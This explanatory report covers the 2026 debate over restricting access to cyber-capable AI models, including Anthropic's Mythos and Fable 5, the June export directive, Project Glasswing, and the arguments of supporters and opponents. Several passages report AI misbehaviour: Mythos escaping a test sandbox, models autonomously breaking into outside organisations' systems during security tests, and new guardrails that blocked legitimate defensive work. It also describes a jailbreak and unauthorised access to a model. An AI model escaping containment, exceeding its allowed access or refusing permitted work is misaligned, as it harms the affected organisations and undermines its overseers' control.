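# Whether restricting access to a dangerous AI model at home reduces global risk or lets rivals catch up

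## What it means to restrict a model, and the cases of 2026

An access restriction on an AI model is any rule or decision that limits who may use the model once its developer has finished it. The debate over such restrictions usually concerns a case like this one. A developer trains a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them, then keeps it from the public, either by choice or because a government orders it to. A rival will probably have an equally capable model some months later. During those months, the restriction keeps the model away from criminals, and the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids can repair their software. It also keeps the model away from everyone at home who would have used it honestly, and criminals may get the same capability anyway once the rival releases its own model.

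The United States faced this choice twice in 2026. The AI company Anthropic first withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview, then took two successor models offline in response to a Commerce Department order. All three were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable in existence at the time.

A developer can restrict a model only while no one else has its weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has a copy of them has the model. When the weights are closed, the model runs on computers the developer controls and customers send it requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse a customer, filter a request or switch the service off. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies on other people's machines.

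The capability lag is the number of months one group of models takes to reach a level of capability that another group has already reached. Analysts measure it between countries (Chinese models behind American ones, for instance) and between open-weight and closed models. A developer can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a more capable one. Distillation requires some access to the stronger model, so a rule about who may use a model can also affect how quickly others copy it.

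### Five measures that the debate confuses

People who argue about "banning" or "pausing" a model may mean any of five measures, which differ in who loses access and whether the developer keeps building.

| Measure | What happens | Who loses access | Does development continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Developers deliberately slow the development of more capable models | Nobody loses an existing model; everyone gets the next one later | More slowly, or not at all for a time |
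| Release delay | The developer holds a finished model back for a time | The public, until release | Yes |
| Gated access | Only vetted organisations use the model, through an interface that the developer controls | Everyone off the list | Yes |
| Ban on foreign users | A government forbids the developer to serve foreign nationals | Foreigners abroad and, depending on the order, foreigners at home and on the developer's own staff | Yes, though some staff may lose the use of the model |
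| Ban on everyone | The developer withdraws the model from all customers | All customers, domestic and foreign | Yes, unless the order also covers work inside the company |

Unlike the other four measures, pacing acts on models that do not exist yet. Under the others, a developer remains free to train a successor and can keep advancing its models internally while the public uses an older one. Two bills before Congress would impose pacing. Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 24 September, a day after Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a companion bill. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would stop the training, modification and fine-tuning of any system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new federal department had its staff and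 safety rules in place.

Governments normally ban foreign users through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Such a ban can also cover foreigners inside the United States, because American export law can treat disclosing controlled technology to them as an export. Before 2026, the US government applied these controls in AI mainly to chips, computing hardware and access to computing power.

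### From Project Glasswing to the June suspension

The first restriction of the year was voluntary. In late March an article in *Fortune* revealed that Anthropic was developing a family of models named Mythos, and on 7 April the company first spoke publicly about Claude Mythos Preview, as the lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026) recounts in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*. In Anthropic's own tests the model found vulnerabilities in every operating system and every browser. When testers asked it to try to escape from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, it got out and then emailed one of the developers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that have no fix because the software's maker does not know about them.

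Anthropic withheld the model from general release and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included banks, software makers and communications companies that together controlled much of US critical infrastructure. The group grew from 20 to 150 organisations, by Forrest's count. This was gated access in the table's terms, and Anthropic made the decision itself.

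The government's first general answer came on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Tom's Hardware reported that an early unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and that a later one gave the government 90 days with each model. The signed version is voluntary and allows up to 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of cyber ability. A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and works with the government to choose those partners. Because this period comes before the release to trusted partners, the public may wait much longer than 30 days, although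 press accounts often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group. The two models were closely related, but Fable 5 had safeguards that sent certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to at least some of the Glasswing partners, and Anthropic said it was also giving access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic had already given government officials a preview of the new model and worked with them to reduce its risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

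Despite that cooperation, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that American export controls had never before been used this way against a frontier model. Anthropic could not tell which users were American citizens, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

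The order therefore had a foreign target but the effect of a domestic ban. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* also notes that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown. Whether officials intended one is disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary from a publication on AI policy, argues that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and chose export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. The supporting evidence is secondhand but fairly direct. An unnamed official told the news site Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

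The shutdown eased in two steps. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide. Anthropic had negotiated rather than gone to court, so its case produced no ruling on whether export law permits such controls. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue the government over its loss of access. During the suspension Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. With that data, it might comply with a second such order by cutting off only foreigners, while the American public kept access.

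The government put similar but milder pressure on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through a request rather than a directive. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes the company's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI expected broader availability within weeks, so the arrangement combined gated access with a release delay.

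### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Anthropic said the letter of 12 June contained no specifics about the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. If it worked well enough, members of the public could have used abilities that Anthropic had meant to reserve for vetted defenders. According to Transformer, the report of the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon, and the official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Some of the president's allies blamed the company. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads a White House technology council, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and announced that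 he had built a cyber weapon.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was trivial. The company said it consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release one. It added that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent process, but that this directive did not meet that standard.

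Anthropic addressed whether this jailbreak gave attackers anything new, but the official was worried about what would happen if the safeguards failed more badly while federal networks were still weak. Anthropic's account is specific, although the company is an interested party and outsiders could not inspect the evidence it describes. Its statement also gives the official's worry some support, since the company concedes that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually.

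Hostility toward Anthropic may also explain the June directive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department had moved to label it a supply-chain risk after it asked for limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* traces that dispute through the courts, where each side has won in part. Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety or hostility lay behind the directive. Two weeks later the administration also sought limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which suggests that hostility was not the whole explanation. But OpenAI received a request before release, while Anthropic's model was already out when the company received an order with a 90-minute deadline.

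### Who decides, as of December 2026

The June order and the June directive are legally compatible, though they look contradictory. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and ten days later the government forced a model off the market. But the disclaimer covers only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including export control. HSF Kramer's lawyers conclude that a developer who declines the voluntary review now risks a sudden export restriction, and they question how voluntary the review is.

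In July the government's role appeared to widen. CNBC, in a report reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of its own cyber programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both partner lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases. The sources could still be right, because a government can leave the release to the company and still choose the customers. The June order itself gives officials a part in choosing early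 partners.

The rules for all this remain secret. The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would begin to use them. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covers. He describes the system as *de facto* licensing.

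The public knows about the framework through leaks to Axios, which The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises. Two of the reported terms would matter a great deal if accurate. The first allows the developer's own employees only limited use of the new model during the 30-day review. This would slow development to the extent that researchers rely on their latest model, making the release delay a mild form of pacing. The second exempts open-source models, so the review would cover closed models, which a developer can still switch off after release, but not the models that no one can recall.

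Officials have also used informal requests to limit foreign access. In the autumn, Washington asked companies including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic stopped the institute's review of Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed itself after a British minister lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

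The one substantial new regulation, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented it as a way to stop foreign firms from getting round the chip controls by renting machines in third countries. The rule also repealed a January 2025 export control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), which was part of a package the administration had already said it would not enforce. The repeal probably does not rule out another order like the one in June, because the bureau can still send "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on a single named company. HSF Kramer expects that the bureau may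 use them for new models.

Other federal activity has so far dealt with supervision inside the companies. On 3 December officials met the signatories of the administration's AI accord, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced limits who may use a model.

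As of early December 2026, no federal statute bans an AI model outright. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Congress that takes office in January will have Democratic majorities and a Republican president to deal with. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety rules for frontier developers, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

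## Why supporters say restriction buys time for defenders

The companies and researchers who make the best case for access restrictions accept that the restricted capability will spread anyway. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, warned that similar capabilities might soon reach developers less committed to safety. Two months later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class "within 6 to 12 months", possibly without safeguards against misuse. Supporters therefore argue that a restriction cannot keep a capability from criminals permanently, but can let the people who repair software use it before attackers do.

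Forecasts made in the spring varied on how much time defenders would have. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who backed Anthropic's programme, estimated that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, quotes a security executive who said Anthropic's own people gave a range of six to 18 months. An organisation that needs a year to replace an old system would have enough time only if the longer forecasts were right.

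### Why a few companies get there first

The argument is older than Mythos. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why dangerous capabilities should appear first at a handful of companies and then spread. They treat a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that its developer spends on computing power for training:

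*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ gives the number of computing operations that the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance a developer can get from that many operations. Both functions rise over time because chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

As costs fall, more developers can afford any given level of performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer also gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect), so by the time others reach the biggest spenders' old level, those spenders have usually reached a higher one. That leaves a "critical period" between when a leader discovers a dangerous capability and when malicious or careless actors get it. Pilz and colleagues wanted governments and leading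 developers to spend this period testing models, sharing what they learn and building defences, partly with the leaders' own stronger models. They also warned that the plan fails if performance approaches a ceiling, because laggards then catch up and the defenders' advantage shrinks, or if a capability is one of those that favour the attacker however good the defender's model is.

In the 2025 post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly forecast what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and when that capability is widely available. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or by seeing the danger earlier. Tests of how much a model helps a novice make a bioweapon are one way to see the danger earlier.

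Toner argued against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep models that terrorists could misuse out of terrorists' reach indefinitely. She compared it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. She wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later, so policing a fixed level of capability would become steadily more intrusive and less effective. But she favoured limited delays, including the usual lag of months or years before an open equivalent of a private frontier model appears. Her argument supports temporary gating for a specific purpose much more than a lasting ban.

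On this view, restriction is also the smaller part of the work. If nobody prepares during the delay, it only postpones the damage. Toner suggests using the time, for example, to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and plan for recovery after a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that society should prepare for dangerous capabilities as well as try to limit them.

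Toner did not promise that a buffer would be long enough, and she worried, among other things, that someone might discover techniques that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Security researchers raised a similar worry within days of the Mythos announcement. The security firm AISLE reported that freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, some of them decades old. However, AISLE had given the models the specific pieces of code that contained the bugs, whereas Anthropic said Mythos had searched whole codebases by itself. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was locating a weak point among millions of lines of code. The AISLE result suggests that skilled attackers already had some of this ability, and that restriction gave defenders a head start mainly over attackers who could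 not build the search tools themselves.

### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

Anthropic tried to use the interval in this way through Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic counts more partners than Forrest does, with roughly 50 at the start and about 150 more from June.

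The partners use the model to look for weaknesses in their own code and in open-source code that others rely on. People then check that each reported flaw is real and tell the software's maintainers, who write a patch for users to install. Meanwhile, the details stay private. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it had found without revealing it to attackers now. The flaws it did describe in April, such as a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any machine running the OpenBSD operating system, already had patches.

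Defenders have to do all of this before comparable models become common, and finding the flaws proved to be the quick part. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them, and it planned to shift its help to those tasks. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, notes that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install a patch after its release. Delays like these can easily use up a six-month head start.

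Under the plan, the public eventually gets models of the same class, once the developer can block their most dangerous uses. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, and an Anthropic product manager told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its guardrails. The two statements are compatible because Fable 5 sent most high-risk requests to an older model. That arrangement kept attackers out only as long as the safeguards held, which is why the reported jailbreak alarmed officials.

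OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, and rests on the same expectation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available, and said the company wanted defenders to have its best tools first. Anthropic chose organisations by how much harm an attack on their software could do, while OpenAI verifies people who apply. For most of the June group, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In April OpenAI began expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

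Under OpenAI's scheme, everyone can use the general model with its normal safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals, and those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without seeing its source code. OpenAI chose this design because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company still makes many of these decisions, however, and under its later rules for the programme, approval is not automatic and a contract cannot guarantee access to the most permissive model. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into products for their own customers.

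Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. On 6 October it launched an expanded three-tier verification programme that qualifying security professionals can apply to join, and it moved Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

This plan suits software unusually well because a model that can find flaws for attackers to exploit can also find them for defenders to fix. Just Security warns that other dangers may need a different response. In biology, for example, Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Toner's suggestions for biosecurity therefore depend much less on early access to a model. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly.

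### What a developer keeps by holding the weights

A developer that restricts a model can widen access later, but it cannot undo an open release, which is a reason to start with restriction when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of Italy, which banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, although anyone could still download the weights. By contrast, Anthropic could widen access to Mythos in stages over six months, and in June it could switch Mythos 5 off within hours.

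Keeping the weights private also lets a developer watch how people use the model. OpenAI runs automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity, and it may limit its most permissive models where it cannot see what users do, such as under zero-data-retention agreements. In September, Anthropic tried to ease this conflict between privacy and oversight with a system that combines zero data retention with automated misuse checks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Stamos feared open-weight models partly because ransomware gangs could use them to find and weaponise bugs without leaving traces for the police. Just Security notes that restricting access may also slow rivals who want to distil the model, though this benefit is separate from protecting hospitals or banks.

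Monitoring has limits even when the developer controls everything. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's identity checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg reported two weeks later that they still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had so far found no intrusion beyond its vendor's environment.

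The intruders apparently used a hosted model rather than a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But if Bloomberg's account is right, two weeks of monitoring had not stopped them. This is a serious problem for supporters, who cite oversight as a main advantage of gated access.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access. He also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have gained access, but he was extrapolating from the Discord group's success and offered no direct evidence. His first point is harder to dismiss, because each organisation that joins the programme gives more defenders access to the model but also adds people who might leak it.

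Delaying release also lets a government ask for tests, safeguards or a staged rollout while the developer still has reason to cooperate. Just Security reports that by spring the Commerce Department's testing centre had agreed with three more companies to evaluate their models before deployment. Officials can still act once a closed model is public, but the June directive showed how disruptive a recall can be. Pre-release conditions bind only the developers a government can reach, however, and Just Security argues that safeguards will work as a strategy only if Chinese open models have them too.

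### Whom the head start leaves out

Glasswing's first partners were mostly very large companies. Just Security lists schools, hospitals and utilities among the organisations that cannot afford advanced defences, and some run old systems that have no patches. Other countries also had little access. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place before it got one, according to CEPS. The Trump administration also reportedly resisted a plan to add 70 organisations.

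Supporters can answer that large firms maintain the software everyone else uses. When Microsoft or a Linux maintainer fixes a flaw, a small clinic that installs the update benefits without needing access to Mythos. Anthropic relied further on this reasoning in June, when it brought in many software vendors along with organisations in power, water and healthcare from more than 15 countries. The argument holds for software that someone still maintains and that users update, but not for a clinic whose system stopped receiving patches years ago. Just Security expects many such organisations to move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access, which would protect them but leave fewer companies responsible for much of the internet's security.

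Some open-source developers want every defender to have the model, Nolan reports. But Anthropic cannot publish it for all defenders without also giving it to attackers, so supporters want to reach those left out by verifying and admitting new users faster. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time.

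### Risks inside the developer

Restricting which customers can use a model does not stop it from escaping and doing harm during the developer's own tests, before it has any customers. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its own models had autonomously broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed records of its own security tests and found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. In September, Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

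Toner excludes machines more capable than people from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to technologies that put new tools in bad actors' hands, but none of adapting to such machines, so she has much less faith that they could. Pilz and colleagues add that a model its developer cannot control would also be hard to use for defence. Internal controls of the kind companies promised under the White House accord address the risk of losing control more directly than any rule about customers. So would the leaked limit on employees' use of a new model during federal review.

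## Why opponents say restriction only helps rivals

Opponents of access restrictions start from the same forecast as supporters, which is that other developers will soon have the restricted capability. Supporters want to spend the months before that happens on repairs. Opponents think those months cost the restricting country more than they cost anyone else, for reasons that form a chain:

1. A restriction binds only the developers a government can reach, so developers elsewhere keep building.
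2. In the meantime, defenders at home lose their best tool for finding and fixing flaws.
3. Customers move to a foreign or open-weight model that Washington cannot switch off, and their money goes with them.
4. With fewer people using the domestic model, the country learns less about what it can do and builds less on top of it.
5. The rival reaches the restricted level anyway. The country is then no safer than if it had released the model at once, and it has lost its lead.

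Few opponents argue every step. Security practitioners talk mostly about the lost tool, while investors and some think tanks talk about the lost customers.

### Two claims inside "stagnation"

Opponents who warn that restriction causes stagnation are making two claims. One is that businesses, hospitals and software teams at home will use less AI, or worse AI, than they otherwise would. The other is that the country's laboratories will take longer to build their next models. Delaying a release slows adoption somewhat, almost by definition, but it does not directly slow research, because the developer can keep training models while the public waits.

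OpenAI's objection to the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol is mainly about adoption. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that government access review "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company accepted the limited preview as the surest way to a broad release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI sells access to these models, so it has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions. It also runs its own gated programme for its most permissive cyber models, so its objection was to the government's review becoming permanent rather than to gating in general.

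Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, published after the administration had restricted both companies, suggests two ways that delaying releases could slow research. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said that laboratories constantly overtaking one another had helped drive the field's rapid progress. That pressure may weaken if they must wait for permission to release models. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the controls "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value a laboratory less if the government can delay its best products. A lower valuation would make it harder to raise money for computing power. David Sacks, who had criticised Anthropic over Mythos, also warned that the country was departing from the president's pro-innovation strategy at its peril.

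Axios described the danger as a government "speed limit" that Chinese rivals would not face. That description fits pacing better than the June measures, which held back finished models but did not restrict training. Levie and Kedrosky may still be right about the indirect effects, but they made their predictions within weeks of the event. The most direct effect on research probably came from the directive's ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees using the two models.

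### The security leaders' letter

The best-known protest came from people whose job is to stop cyberattacks. On 14 June, two days after the directive, a group led by Alex Stamos published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Early signatories included the computer scientist Paul Vixie, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The list grew from more than 40 names that evening to nearly 150 two days later.

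The signatories asked the government to lift the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks in future, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (2026). They conceded that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but said they were "not uniquely good". They argued that the reported jailbreak only let users review code for security problems, which is not an offensive ability. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* (2026), they named other models with similar abilities, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and the open-source Chinese model Kimi.

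One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She found that the technique amounted to the words "Fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a more worrying account in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), saying the jailbreak got Fable to write proofs of concept, short programs which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Security teams use these every day to understand what they have to fix, but an attacker can also start from one, so the letter's line between code review and offence is less clear than its signatories suggest.

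Opponents also worry about precedent. If the government punishes a company because its model can identify vulnerabilities, other companies may remove that ability from their models, but Chinese developers and state-backed hackers are unlikely to do the same. Moussouris said that any fix for the jailbreak would make the model less useful to defenders. By her account, that soon happened. In early July, after the controls had ended, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* said that new guardrails were interrupting legitimate defensive work and passing it to weaker models.

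The letter is a weaker argument against gated access than against a total ban. Stamos had supported Project Glasswing in April, and Moussouris asked the government to restore defenders' access "including within Project Glasswing". They objected to a directive that took the models away from vetted defenders along with everyone else.

The signatories' claim that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good is also in some tension with their claim that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders". If the models are not uniquely good, attackers gain little from them, but defenders also lose little without them. Both claims can be true if the models are somewhat better than the alternatives. The loss is then real but modest, and the signatories' claim that the controls had kneecapped defenders looks too strong.

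### Saxe's case for giving defenders everything

Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, goes further than the letter. Saxe, who has had a long career in security, starts by observing that defenders were losing well before AI. When the companies he worked for hired people to test their defences by attacking them, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. Every organisation has a backlog of old software and known weaknesses that its staff never have time to clear.

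Saxe infers that attackers do not need more zero-days. If a shortage of new flaws had been holding them back, AI tools should by now have produced a surge in breaches, and he sees none. Defenders, by contrast, are short of labour, which AI could supply. He imagines a hundred software agents for every human security engineer, finding and fixing bugs, spotting misconfigured systems and eventually making repairs by themselves.

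Getting there would take a lot of engineering on top of the models, and Saxe argues that a locked-down model will not bring it about. He wants as many different defenders as possible to have frontier models, including junior engineers, open-source enthusiasts and academics, most of whom would never be on a list like Glasswing's. As a precedent, he cites the foundational work that graduate students and professors did on fuzzing, a method of finding bugs by feeding a program malformed input. This is the best version of the claim that a restricting country learns less. A gated programme also produces knowledge, as Glasswing's results show, but only from the people it admits.

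Saxe also points to two earlier cases in which, he says, wide availability favoured defenders. Officials tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and critics later raised similar fears about Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing exploits. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence supported doing so.

The absence of a surge in breaches is relevant, but it comes from a period when developers kept their strongest cyber models behind vetting or filters, so it is weak evidence of what would follow an unrestricted release of Mythos. Saxe's point about backlogs also supports both sides, since a security team that cannot fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from a longer list. He responds that agents will fix flaws as well as find them. As of June, however, Glasswing's partners were finding flaws faster than people could verify and patch them.

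### A gate around a model or around a capability

*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that restricting access to a model controls who can use it easily, but everyone else can get the same result by other means. It contends that weeks after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, security firms were getting comparable results with models anyone could obtain. It also cites the Japanese developer Sakana AI's own assessment that its product Fugu, a system that coordinates several models, matched Mythos and Fable.

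R Street adds that the 18-day shutdown did damage unrelated to security by helping Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheaper and nearly as good, and by showing foreign customers that Washington could switch off an American model. It cites GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released on 13 June, a day after the directive. R Street says the model scores within one percentage point of leading American ones at about a fifth of the price, but it does not name the test. Zhipu's founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of frontier models elsewhere. R Street expects developers in cities such as Jakarta or Nairobi to use whichever models are available and stay available.

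The directive may have sent customers to GLM 5.2, but it did not lead Zhipu to build the model, which was released on 13 June and was obviously in development long before the 12th. R Street also reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to remove the model's safety controls. This supports the institute's claim that capabilities spread despite restrictions, and it is also what supporters of restriction want defenders to prepare for.

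### What AISLE and Vidoc tested

R Street's main evidence that the capability had spread comes from two security companies, AISLE and Vidoc. The institute writes that both matched Mythos by coordinating older open-weight models against the same codebases, but neither company's published test did that.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort writes that in April AISLE, the company he founded, took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. One flaw was in the FreeBSD operating system, where a function copies data from the network into a space with room for 96 more bytes without checking the length, so up to 304 bytes can spill over. All eight models spotted this in a single reply, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

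The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug was much harder, because finding it requires careful reasoning about numbers that wrap around when they grow too large. Only one of eight models recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another classified the code as secure.

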